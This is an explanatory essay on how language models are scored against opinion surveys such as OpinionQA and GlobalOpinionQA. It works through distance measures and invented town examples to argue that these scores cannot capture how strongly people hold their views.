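# Scoring language models against opinion surveys, and why the scores miss how strongly views are held

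## What is being matched, and what intensity is

To test whether a language model represents a population, researchers often ask it survey questions and compare its answers with the share of people who chose each option. In each of two invented towns, Ashby and Morton, 60% of residents say yes and 40% say no when asked whether the council should build a relief road across the old burial ground. The opponents in Ashby think the road is a slight waste of money, and most would drop the matter in return for a new bus shelter. The opponents in Morton have parents and grandparents in the burial ground, and would refuse any payment or favour from the council. A model that gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40% matches both towns perfectly.

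Political theorists worried about the intensity of preferences long before anyone polled a language model. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, describe two couples deciding what to do after dinner. Three of the four have a preference but don't much care whether they play bridge, go to the movies, listen to music or sit and chat. The fourth, Mr. Smith, is tired, can't face bridge, and cares a good deal about the choice. Counting each person's preference once gives his the same weight as the others'.

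The problem has come back in pluralistic alignment, the effort to build AI systems that reflect people who disagree with one another. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) concluded that earlier methods for training models on diverse preferences allow preferences to differ in direction but generally assume that they are all equally strong. Their criticism concerns training data, but it applies at least as well to the survey tests.

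### From answers to a distribution

An opinion distribution is the share of a population that gives each answer to a survey question. Each respondent picks one option, and the analyst calculates the fraction who picked each. Pollsters rarely reach a perfect cross-section of the population, so they often weight the answers. For example, if young renters make up 10% of a town but only 5% of respondents, each young renter's answer counts about double.

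*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) defines the distribution of human answers to question q as D(q) = Σ w(h) · F(h, q), where F(h, q) is the option that person h chose, w(h) is that person's weight, and the weights add up to one. Its dataset, OpinionQA, draws on polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. GlobalOpinionQA, introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), uses the unweighted share of each country's respondents. OpinionQA's weights correct only for who happened to reply, not for how much people care, so a furious respondent and a bored one from the same demographic group can carry identical weights.

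A language model has no respondents to count, so the share for each answer has to come from probabilities. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Santurkar and colleagues present the survey question as multiple choice with lettered options and record the probability of each letter. They ignore all other continuations and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to one. If a model gives 0.45 to "A" for yes and 0.30 to "B" for no, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other text, the rescaled distribution is 60% yes and 40% no. They handle refusals separately, for both people and models.

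None of this requires the model to have opinions. Santurkar and colleagues call "LM opinions" a convenient abbreviation and take the models to reflect the views of the humans involved in making them. The comparison is between the probability a model gives an answer and the share of people who choose it. A model that puts 99% on "yes" matches a town where nearly everyone says "yes" well, whether or not the residents feel strongly about it.

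One can also get a distribution from a model by generating many individual answers and counting them, or by asking the model to state the percentages. The choice of method can change the score a lot. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls these two methods emulation and estimation, and compares them on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. It measures error as the share of probability that would have to move to another option to match the human answers. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model with assistant training, had an average error of 43% when it answered as individual participants and 19% when it stated percentages. The matching base model, which had only learned to continue text, had average errors of 27% and 22%. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on stated percentages, had an average error of 14%. Spreading the probability evenly over the four options would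 give an error of 27%.

So "the model's opinion distribution" is slightly misleading, since the same model can give two rather different distributions on the same questions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of the field, warns against treating first-token probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentages as interchangeable. But all three methods produce a list with one share per option, so switching between them can make the 60 to 40 split more or less accurate but can't distinguish Ashby from Morton.

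### Distributional pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model that matches these shares distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population, meaning that for a given prompt the model is as likely to give each response as that population is. This condition concerns only how often each response is given. Wu and Bodhwani write it as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where x is the question, y is an answer, g is the chosen reference group, and M and H stand for the model and the humans.

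Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two other kinds of pluralism, and a question that Wu and Bodhwani use, whether a city should expand its car-free streets, shows how they differ:

- Overton pluralism, which takes its name from the range of ideas a public finds acceptable, asks the model to present all the reasonable answers, such as broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and keeping current access.
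- Steerable pluralism asks the model to follow a perspective that somebody specifies, for instance one that puts access for people with limited mobility first.

A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as the population does. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should produce those answers at those rates.

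Sorensen and colleagues had in mind applications where a model simulates or stands in for a population. They mention running simulations with many artificial agents, trying out a survey before human respondents see it, helping with survey design, and studying the internet as a cultural artifact. How much the missing intensity matters depends on the application. Somebody piloting a questionnaire wants to know how many people will tick each box, so the 60 to 40 split is all they need. Missing intensity is a bigger problem for somebody simulating the politics of Morton, because what happens next depends mostly on whether the opponents march or stay at home.

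Sorensen and colleagues acknowledged limits to the idea. A model that reproduces frequencies will often produce common opinions, including harmful ones, although a filter for reasonable answers might help. Somebody also has to choose the population, and the right choice is not obvious for a general product like ChatGPT. Many open-ended requests have no frequency data. In some settings, such as customer support, nobody wants a model that answers at random in the right proportions.

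Those limits don't include strength of opinion, but it does appear elsewhere in the same paper, in a proposal for what Sorensen and colleagues call jury-pluralistic benchmarks. Each member of a panel assigns a number to every response, and a welfare function combines the numbers into one score. Under some welfare functions, people who care a great deal can count for more than people who barely care. Sorensen and colleagues also list drawbacks: the approach assumes that people's values can go on a common scale, the numbers people report might not be comparable, and simply adding them leaves the result open to what they call "fanatical influence".

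Probably the best defence of counting respondents is that a share of them means the same thing in every town, and people can't increase their share by expressing their views more forcefully. Anyone who wants to measure intensity as well has to work out how to compare it between places and how to handle exaggeration, so it helps to define intensity precisely.

### Position and intensity

*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024), a study of how well surveys identify people who will act on their opinions, defines a number u between −1 and 1 for each person and each proposed change to the status quo. The closer u is to 1, the more likely the person is to spend money, time or effort supporting the change, for example by donating or voting. The closer it is to −1, the more likely they are to spend them opposing it.

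The sign of u gives the person's position, which is positive if they favor the change and negative if they favor the status quo. The absolute value |u| is the intensity, or how strongly they prefer one to the other. An opponent in Ashby might have a u of −0.1 and an opponent in Morton a u of −0.9, but a yes-or-no survey would record only the minus sign for each.

Because u compares a specific proposal with the status quo, intensity depends on both the person and the proposal. Cavaillé and colleagues point out that someone can feel strongly about a policy area but have only moderately intense preferences about a reform because they are fairly content with current policy. Someone else may care little about the area but be dissatisfied enough to give the reform moderate support. If Morton's council moved the road fifty metres to the east, the opponents' u could rise from −0.9 to nearly zero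 without any change in how they feel about their dead.

Intensity is also distinct from emotion. Psychologists use the similar term "attitude intensity" for the strength of an emotional reaction, but Cavaillé and colleagues say explicitly that they mean something else. If one resident weeps at the council meeting and then does nothing more, while another does not cry but spends every weekend for a year fighting the road, the second has the more intense preference under their definition.

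Nobody can observe u directly. Cavaillé and colleagues describe it as a summary of a complex mental state that researchers can only measure imperfectly. It is also unclear whether one person's intensity can be put on the same scale as another's, a problem known as interpersonal comparability. Tying u to costly action helps somewhat because actions are visible, but a 50-dollar donation is a sacrifice for one household and trivial for another. People also don't all mean the same thing when they call an issue "extremely important". Claiming that Morton's opponents care nine times as much as Ashby's therefore requires much more evidence than claiming that they care more.

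### Certainty, extremity and absolute commitment

In ordinary speech, people call several other properties of an opinion "strength," and it is easy to mistake a measure of one for a measure of another.

*Documenting Individual Differences in the Propensity to Hold Attitudes With Certainty* (DeMarree, Petty and colleagues, 2020) defines certainty as a person's sense that an attitude is valid, clear in their mind or correct. An engineer in Ashby who has read the traffic study and is sure the road will not relieve anything, but would make no effort to stop it, has high certainty and low intensity. In practice the two will often go together, because attitudes held with certainty predict behaviour better than attitudes held with doubt. Cavaillé and colleagues define u to include every feature of an attitude that affects the decision to act, so certainty can raise |u|. But certainty and intensity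 are still different quantities, and asking people how sure they are will not reveal what they would give up.

Extremity is how far an answer is from the scale's neutral point. On a scale from −3 to 3, people who answer 2 and −2 take opposite positions with equal extremity. DeMarree and colleagues call extremity "conceptually orthogonal" to the strength of an attitude, by which they mean how lasting and consequential the attitude is. Somebody can hold a moderate view that is stable and guides what they do, or an extreme one that the next conversation will change. Cavaillé and colleagues give the political example of a respondent who reports strong support for abortion rights because strong Democrats are supposed to, but who cares much less than the answer suggests.

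Extremity matters most for the survey tests, because it is the nearest thing to intensity that they contain. Many questions in GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA have graded options, which mix position and strength, such as a range from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A distribution over such options holds some information about intensity, since Cavaillé and colleagues found that people at the ends of the scale behaved differently from people nearer the middle. With graded options, Ashby and Morton might well have had different distributions, with Ashby's opponents choosing "somewhat oppose" and Morton's choosing "strongly oppose". But if the road had become a party issue in Ashby, mild opponents there could have ticked "strongly oppose" out of party loyalty, and the two towns would have looked alike again.

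Absolute commitment is the refusal to trade a thing for any amount of another good. Psychologists call values held this way protected or sacred, and *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) describes them as absolute values that people resist trading off with other values, particularly economic ones. The opponents of the road in Morton hold such a value about the burial ground. Absolute commitment is different from intensity, which is how far a person will go. A landowner beside the route might fight the road as hard as any Morton family, with the same u of −0.9, but settle once the council offered enough money. Because u is the same for both, it can't be used to tell which of them would refuse any offer.

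A person can also have an absolute commitment but a u near zero. Baron and Spranca theorise that protected values are rules about actions rather than consequences, and that they therefore tend to be agent-relative, meaning the rule binds what the person does more than what happens in the world. A Morton resident could refuse any sum to sign away a family grave but feel no duty to stop the council from digging up the rest. That resident's commitment is absolute, though their u on the road might be quite close to zero.

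## Computing the score in OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

For each question, both benchmarks measure how far the model's opinion distribution is from the human one and average the results over hundreds or thousands of questions. Researchers make a choice at almost every step, and some of those choices can change the score a lot even when the model's answers stay the same.

### The survey and the population

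OpinionQA has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. The respondents belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, about 10,000 people whom Pew recruits by writing to randomly selected US addresses. Each poll covered a theme, such as guns, privacy or trust in science, and had between about 2,500 and 10,200 respondents. Santurkar and colleagues edited the questions as little as possible. They rewrote questions that referred to an earlier one so that each made sense alone, and left out questions whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer.

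The population is either the whole sample or one of 60 demographic groups. Each group is defined by a single trait, so there is a group for Democrats and one for widowed people, but none for widowed Democrats. OpinionQA uses Pew's weights to compute the shares for both the whole sample and the groups.

GlobalOpinionQA compares countries instead. Durmus and colleagues took 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, which tracks beliefs and values internationally over time. They acknowledge that treating a country as one population overlooks disagreements within it.

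### Putting the question to the model

In OpinionQA's default setting, the model sees only the question and its lettered options. Santurkar and colleagues keep the options in Pew's order, because on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all" the order is part of the meaning. To test whether a model can answer as a particular group would, they add context in one of three ways. For Democrats, the prompt might include an earlier survey question about party with "Democrat" as the answer, a short biographical statement, or an instruction to pretend to be a Democrat.

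They then read off the probability of each letter and rescaled. OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 likeliest next tokens, and the interface of AI21 Labs, the other developer in the study, returned only 10, so a letter could be missing from the list. They gave any missing letter the largest probability it could have had. They also checked how much probability fell on all the letters together before rescaling, and the average was typically at least 30%. That is enough to show that the models were following the format, but for some of them the rescaling may have discarded more than half of the probability.

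Durmus and colleagues tested one model, an Anthropic assistant. Their prompt ends partway through an answer, just after an opening bracket, so that the natural next token is an option's letter. They ran it under three conditions:

- The default prompt gives the survey question as it stands.
- The country prompt asks how someone from a named country would answer. They tried six countries.
- The language prompt gives the question in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. The model did the translating, and native speakers rated samples of its work between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5.

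### Three distances

Suppose a survey asks the residents of Morton how much they trust their council, and two models answer the same question.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Model X | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Model Y | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Both models assign 20 percentage points too few to "not at all". Model X puts those points on the neighbouring option, while Model Y puts them at the opposite end of the scale. Most people would say Model Y's error is worse.

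The total variation distance is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to other options to match the residents' distribution. If p is the residents' distribution and q the model's, the distance is ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where i runs over the options. For Model X that is ½ × (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Model Y also gets 0.2, because the formula does not account for which options are close to each other.

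The Wasserstein distance, which some papers call the earth mover's distance, also counts how far the misplaced probability has to move. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, write it as the minimum of Σ γᵢⱼ d(i, j) over all ways of turning one distribution into the other, where γᵢⱼ is the amount moved from option i to option j and d(i, j) is the distance between them. When neighbouring options are one step apart, the distance is the sum of the absolute gaps between the two distributions' running totals after every option except the last. The residents' running totals are 20%, 40% and 60%. Model X's are 20%, 40% and 80%, so its distance is 0.2. Model Y's are 40%, 60% and 80%, so its distance is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. Model Y is three times as far from the residents because its 20 misplaced points have to move three steps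 rather than one.

The Jensen-Shannon distance compares two distributions, p and q, by measuring how far each is from their midpoint, m = ½(p + q). It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ), which grows as p puts probability where m has little. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), and the distance is its square root. With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and distance both range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. For Model X, the midpoint is 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%, the divergence is 0.049 and the distance is 0.22. Model Y has the same divergence and distance because its numbers are the same, in a different order.

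| Distance from the residents | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein, in steps | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it takes into account how far apart the answers are on the scale. In their example, every person answers "a great deal", one model puts everything on "a fair amount" and another puts everything on "not at all". Under total variation or the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the two models would be equally wrong, even though the first model's answer is only one step away from the people's answer.

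Durmus and colleagues don't argue for the Jensen-Shannon distance over other measures, and they say their method works with others. But the distance ignores the order of the answer options, which suits some of their data. One question asks which of seven countries the respondent would most trust to stop a massacre abroad, and France, Japan and Russia have no sensible order. Another uses a scale from 0 to 10 but lists the options out of sequence, so that "very important" comes between 1 and 2. A Wasserstein distance based on that listed order would be meaningless.

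### From distance to score

OpinionQA's score, for a set of questions Q, is

A = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − W(q)/(N − 1)],

where W(q) is the Wasserstein distance on question q and N is the number of options, not counting refusal. Dividing by N − 1, the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other, keeps the result between 0 and 1. Model X scores 1 − 0.2/3 = 0.93 on the trust question and Model Y scores 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.80. GlobalOpinionQA's score is the average of 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which gives both models 0.78. So 0.93 on one benchmark and 0.78 on the other can describe the same answers.

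Some questions end with a hedging option, such as "neither" or "about the same", that doesn't belong at the end of the scale. Santurkar and colleagues give it the mean of the other options' values, so "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad" get 1, 2 and 1.5. This is sensible, but it doesn't fit the formula well. With three options, N − 1 is 2, although the two furthest answers are only one step apart. Read literally, the formula can't score such a question below 0.5.

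A model that spreads its probability evenly over an ordered set of options can't score below 0.5, even if every respondent picks the same extreme answer. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, found that an even spread was 0.178 from the human answers on about 500 OpinionQA questions. If they scaled their distances from 0 to 1, as the size of the numbers suggests, a model that used no information about the respondents would score about 0.82, and a score of 0.85 would be only slightly better.

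The last step is to average the scores across questions, counting every question equally. Topics therefore count in proportion to how many questions Pew asked about them. OpinionQA has 155 questions on attitudes to gender, 73 on guns and 4 on abortion, so a model could get abortion completely wrong and its score would barely drop. When Santurkar and colleagues measure steering, they take the best result from three kinds of prompt on each question before averaging. That shows what a model can do with the right prompt for each question, but it overstates what a user would get from any one kind of prompt.

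### Refusals and "don't know"

Santurkar and colleagues exclude refusals when they compute the distance, because a refusal has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". Survey respondents refused about 1.5% of the time. The base models gave refusal a probability between 13% and 21%, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, gave it 2%.

"Not sure" is harder to classify. One Pew question asks whether something is always, sometimes, rarely or never acceptable, with "not sure" as the fifth option. If "not sure" counts as a hedging option, it gets 2.5, the middle of the scale, but otherwise it gets 5 and is scored as a stronger objection than "never acceptable".

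GlobalOpinionQA seems to treat "don't know" as another answer. Several of the prompts that Durmus and colleagues print include "DK/Refused" as a lettered option, and their formula covers all the options without removing it. This can change the score a good deal. Suppose 54% of a country says yes, 36% says no and 10% doesn't know, while a model gives 60% to yes, 40% to no and nothing to "don't know". The model matches the country's ratio of yes to no exactly, but its Jensen-Shannon score is only 0.77. Dropping "don't know" and rescaling the other answers would raise the score to 1.

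Later papers differ in how they handle answers such as "refused." *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed "refuse to answer" and "not applicable" because so few people chose them. Suh and colleagues keep "refused" as a fifth option in the example they use to explain their training method.

### What the 2023 tests found

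Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, ranging from 350 million to 178 billion parameters. All 60 demographic groups were closer in opinion to the overall US population than any model was. On most topics, the gap between a model and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

The scores for individual groups ranged from 0.661 (text-davinci-003 and very conservative people) to 0.835 (ada and people who had not finished high school). Ada, a base model with only 350 million parameters, had the highest score for most groups. Spreading probability evenly across the answer options also scores well, which makes ada's result less surprising than it would be if the score measured understanding. Training on human feedback made most of the OpenAI models score worse, partly because text-davinci-003 tended to put nearly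 all its probability on one option.

The training also changed whom the models resembled. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models moved towards liberal, educated and well-off people. Every model was a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services. Telling a model which group to imitate usually helped a little, but the groups it had represented worst generally still scored lower than the others. A model's leanings also varied by topic, and even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion.

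Durmus and colleagues found that their model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring the answers closest to those of countries where people speak those languages. Naming a country in the prompt did, on average, but the model often matched that country poorly on individual questions. For example, about 31% of both Russians and Americans said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when the prompt asked about someone from Russia. With the Russia prompt, it gave "morally acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen it. A rise in the average score would not reveal that the model had replaced divided opinion with a stereotype.

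Neither team presented a high score as a goal in itself. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe and warn against optimising for it indiscriminately.

### Training on the surveys

Later researchers have trained models directly on survey answers, mostly to predict polls rather than to give an assistant representative opinions. Suh and colleagues built a dataset, SubPOP, with 3,229 questions from Pew polls outside OpinionQA for training and 133 from another American survey for testing. They trained four open models to reproduce the answers of 22 groups by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, then tested them on OpinionQA.

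The trained models' average Wasserstein distance was between 0.094 and 0.106. Without training, the best prompts had given between 0.138 and 0.173, which for the weakest model was barely better than an even spread. Suh and colleagues estimated the lowest distance a model could be expected to reach by resampling the human respondents and comparing the new sample with the original, which gave 0.031. Their best model closed a little over half of the gap between an even spread and that floor. Extrapolating from smaller training sets, they estimate that 25 times as much data would bring one of the models to about 0.07.

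These two reference points make the numbers much easier to interpret, but unfortunately most papers don't report them. The training also worked for groups the models had not trained on, such as particular age bands, so the models had learned more than the answers for the 22 groups in their training data.

Cao and colleagues did something similar with 65 countries in the World Values Survey. The average score of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, rose from 0.613 to 0.823. The model scored higher on familiar questions in new countries (0.88 to 0.89) than on new questions (about 0.78). On the Pew half of GlobalOpinionQA, which it had not trained on, its score for a sample of ten countries rose from 0.617 to 0.767.

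However, much of the improvement had little to do with which country the prompt named. As a control, Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each prompt with a random one, and the trained model still scored 0.786. It seems to have learned mainly what survey answers look like in general, and to a lesser extent how they differ between countries. Its predictions also varied less between countries than people's answers do.

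Scores from different papers may not be comparable, even when the papers are said to use the same measure. Cao and colleagues describe their measure as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon *divergence* and say that Durmus and colleagues used it too, but Durmus and colleagues wrote *distance*, which is the square root of the divergence. On the trust question, Model X scores 0.78 with the distance and 0.95 with the divergence.

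Huang and colleagues raised a more basic objection to this kind of training. If researchers already have some survey answers to train on, they could skip the model and report those answers. Across five surveys, a small sample of real answers was on average 0.135 steps from the full results. Models without this training were between about 0.79 and 0.96 steps away, and standard training on the sample brought them to between 0.119 and 0.139, hardly better than the sample. Huang and colleagues' own method, which also teaches the model how answers differ between groups such as rural and urban respondents, brought the distance down to between 0.103 and 0.113. These distances are in steps, so they can't be compared with those of Suh and colleagues.

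They also report gains on Cao and colleagues' data, but that comparison is doubtful. The baseline figures they list for two Qwen3 models match, to three decimal places, the figures Cao and colleagues reported for two different models, so some of the gain could come from the change of model.

### Scores from 2026

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. When the model stated the percentages directly, their average distance from the survey results was 0.090 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to an OpinionQA score of 0.91.

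Distances varied widely around that average, reaching 0.396 for the worst combination of question and group. The model did somewhat worse with conservative groups, but about equally well across gender and race. Gong and colleagues could predict around half of the variation in error on new questions from the group and the wording alone, which helps a pollster decide when to trust the model and when to ask people.

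In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) applied OpinionQA's formula to Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.2% on questions that didn't mention religion and 90.2% on those that did. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%. They conclude that the models represent Asian opinion well in general but fail on religion.

They also computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, neither of which depends on the order of the answer options. But by both measures, Gemini was slightly closer to people on religious questions than on the rest, and GPT-4o-mini's Jensen-Shannon figure hardly changed. The gap on religion therefore depends on the distance used, and it may partly reflect differences in the number and type of answer options.

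One pair of their numbers looks even more contradictory, almost certainly because the two describe different questions. For a small Llama model in Taiwan, they list an OpinionQA score of 0.95 next to a Jensen-Shannon figure of 0.81 to 0.88, which is close to the maximum possible disagreement. A Jensen-Shannon figure of 0.81 means that roughly two-thirds or more of the probability is on the wrong options, even if the figure is a distance and not a divergence. All of that probability has to move at least one step, so on five evenly spaced options the OpinionQA score for the same questions couldn't be higher than about 0.84. Most likely, the 0.95 covers non-religious questions and the Jensen-Shannon figure covers religious ones.

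## What a perfect score can hide

Suppose none of these measurement problems arose. The sample is huge, the options have a natural order, and everyone agrees on the distance. A model that gives each answer in exactly the right proportion would then score 1 on both benchmarks, but nobody could tell from the score whether the town it matches is Ashby or Morton.

### Why intensity can't change the score

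Every resident has an answer and an intensity. To score a model on one question, a researcher does three things:

1. Count the residents who gave each answer and divide by the number of residents. Call these shares p.
2. Get the model's shares, q, by any of the usual methods.
3. Put p and q into a formula, which gives a score f(p, q).

Step 1 discards the intensities, and neither later step restores them. Ashby and Morton both have p = (0.6, 0.4), so any given q gets the same score for both towns. This is true for any f that compares two lists of shares, including the Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distances. A perfect score shows only that q equals p.

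Polling more people only measures p more precisely. Asking more questions or splitting the residents into demographic groups doesn't help if the two towns also have equal shares on those questions and within those groups.

The argument also applies to models. Suppose two models both give "yes" a 60% probability, and a user asks each to describe the road's opponents. One writes about ratepayers who think the road is slightly poor value, and the other about families who would refuse any payment. Neither benchmark evaluates these descriptions, so the models get the same score.

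OpinionQA already includes questions about importance, such as how important it is to respondents, personally, to live in a community that is a good place to raise children. But it scores each question separately, so adding a follow-up question about importance would not make the scores reflect which side cares more. Suppose 40% of Morton's residents say the road matters a great deal to them, and all of them are opponents. In a third invented town, Calder, 40% also say this, but all of them are supporters.

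| | Matters a great deal | Doesn't matter much |
|---|---|---|
| Morton, yes | 0% | 60% |
| Morton, no | 40% | 0% |
| Calder, yes | 40% | 20% |
| Calder, no | 0% | 40% |

In both towns, 60% say yes and 40% say the road matters a great deal. A model that gives those shares scores 1 on both questions in both towns, even though the people who care a great deal say yes in one town and no in the other. To tell the towns apart, a researcher needs the joint distribution (the share of people at each combination of position and intensity), which can't be worked out from separate results for the two questions.

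Real tests have found models that reproduce the share of people choosing each answer well but the connections between answers poorly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, used language models as stand-ins for 100 Lithuanian employees on 68 questions about work. Fourteen of the models were "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of text. Averaged over the employees, these probabilities were much closer to the human shares than the same models' rounded answers were. Yet 33 of the 47 ordinary text-generating models did better than every decision model at reproducing which answers tend to go together. One likely reason is that a decision model produces a separate distribution for each question, with nothing explicit linking the answers.

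### When the options are graded

A good objection to this argument is that Ashby and Morton answered a yes-or-no question, while many survey questions also ask how strongly people hold their views. One Pew question in OpinionQA asks about limiting the number of Chinese students in the US, with options from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". A World Values Survey question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether employers should put nationals ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce, with options from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". To get a perfect score on questions like these, a model needs the right shares of strong supporters and strong opponents. The argument from shares still holds, but only for differences in intensity that the options don't record.

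This reply is correct about perfect scores but much less convincing about the scores models actually get, because you can't tell from a score below 1 which kind of error lowered it. Suppose a town answers a question with four graded options, and two models try to match its answers.

| | Strongly favour | Favour | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Model Q | 30% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
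| Model R | 10% | 0% | 60% | 30% |

The people split 50 to 50, with mild supporters and determined opponents. Model Q also splits 50 to 50, but with determined supporters and mild opponents. Model R has the right number of people at each end of the scale, but it counts all the mild supporters, 40% of the town, as mild opponents. The table below also includes a model that puts 25% on every option.

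| | Model Q | Model R | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA score, options merged into favour and oppose | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| OpinionQA score, four options | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| GlobalOpinionQA score, four options | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

With two options, Model Q gets a perfect score even though it reverses the intensities. With four options, the reversal lowers its score, so the graded options help somewhat. But the reversal lowers the score exactly as much as moving 40% of the town to the other side does. The even spread scores better than both models, even though it contains no information about which side feels more strongly.

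The models tie because OpinionQA spaces the options evenly. Santurkar and colleagues map them to 1, 2, 3 and 4, which makes the step from "favour" to "oppose" the same size as the step from "favour" to "strongly favour". Model Q moves 20% of the people one step at each end of the scale, and Model R moves 40% one step across the middle. Both models therefore move people an average of 0.4 steps out of a possible 3.

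The tie disappears with other spacings. Let a be the distance between the mild and strong options on the same side, and b the distance between the two mild options. The full scale is then 2a + b long, Model Q scores 1 − 0.4a/(2a + b), and Model R scores 1 − 0.4b/(2a + b). If changing sides counts for twice as much as changing strength, Q gets 0.90 and R gets 0.80. If it counts for half as much, Q gets 0.84 and R gets 0.92. So which model scores higher depends on the spacing. Integers are a natural default, but using them means assuming that a mild supporter is as far from a strong supporter as from a mild opponent.

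The right spacing isn't obvious. Suppose the strong options stood for a u of 0.9 and −0.9, and the mild ones for 0.1 and −0.1, like the opponents in Morton and Ashby. Model R would then score 0.96 and Model Q 0.82. This spacing seems about right for predicting who will turn up to a protest, since mild supporters and opponents will mostly stay at home, but it would be absurd for predicting what a poll will show.

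The Jensen-Shannon distance does put Model Q ahead of Model R, but not because Q has the right number of people on each side. The distance doesn't depend on the order of the options, so it doesn't reflect the fact that "favour" and "strongly favour" are on the same side. A third model, S, could turn all the mild supporters into strong ones, giving 50%, 0%, 20% and 30%. S has the right 50 to 50 split, but its GlobalOpinionQA score is 0.45, slightly below Model R's 0.48. R and S both give 0% to an option that 40% of people chose, and the distance penalises that heavily whichever options those people are moved to.

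Combining the two distances doesn't solve this. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scores OpinionQA answers partly by an equal mixture of the Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distances, to balance sensitivity to order with overall similarity. Subtracting that mixture from 1 gives scores of 0.76 for Q, 0.67 for R and 0.66 for S. R misplaces 40% of the town but still scores slightly higher than S, which gets every person's side right.

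The shares also lack the information that any distance would need to distinguish two very different mistakes about the people. Model Q's shares are the people's shares in reverse order. They fit a town where everyone kept their side and the two sides swapped strengths equally as well as a town where everyone changed sides and kept their strength.

A model can also miss most of the strong answers with little effect on its OpinionQA-style score. Suppose people choose one end or the other of a five-point scale 30% of the time, and a model does so only 5% of the time. If the missing 25% of answers moved one step inwards and everything else matched, the model would score 0.94. Models do tend to err in this direction. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite earlier work in which simulated samples matched human averages but varied too little.

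Researchers can also lose strong answers when they turn a model's probabilities into a single answer. For the decision models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė by default average the scale points, weighted by probability, and round the result, so a model that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 gets a 3.

People with strong views can also get low scores because of how the scores are calculated, however well a model represents them. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) scores each model against each survey respondent by dividing the distance between their answers by the width of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose a model picks at random among four options. A respondent with a strong view, at either end of the scale, is on average 1.5 steps from the model's answer and can expect a score of 0.50. One with a mild view, at either middle option, is on average 1 step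 away and can expect 0.67. The average scores of the ten real models ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, so this effect could be as large as the difference between the best model and the worst. Before concluding that a model neglects people with strong views, researchers should check how those people would score against random answers.

### What graded options still leave out

A model can predict exactly what share of people choose each graded option and still miss how much more one issue matters to them than another. A Morton resident who strongly opposes the road might also strongly oppose moving bin collection from Tuesday to Thursday. She ticks the same box for both, although she would accept any collection day to save the graves. Each question has its own scale, and she never has to choose between the two issues. The benchmark's average gives both questions equal weight, so a model loses as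 much for misjudging opinion on the bins as on the burial ground.

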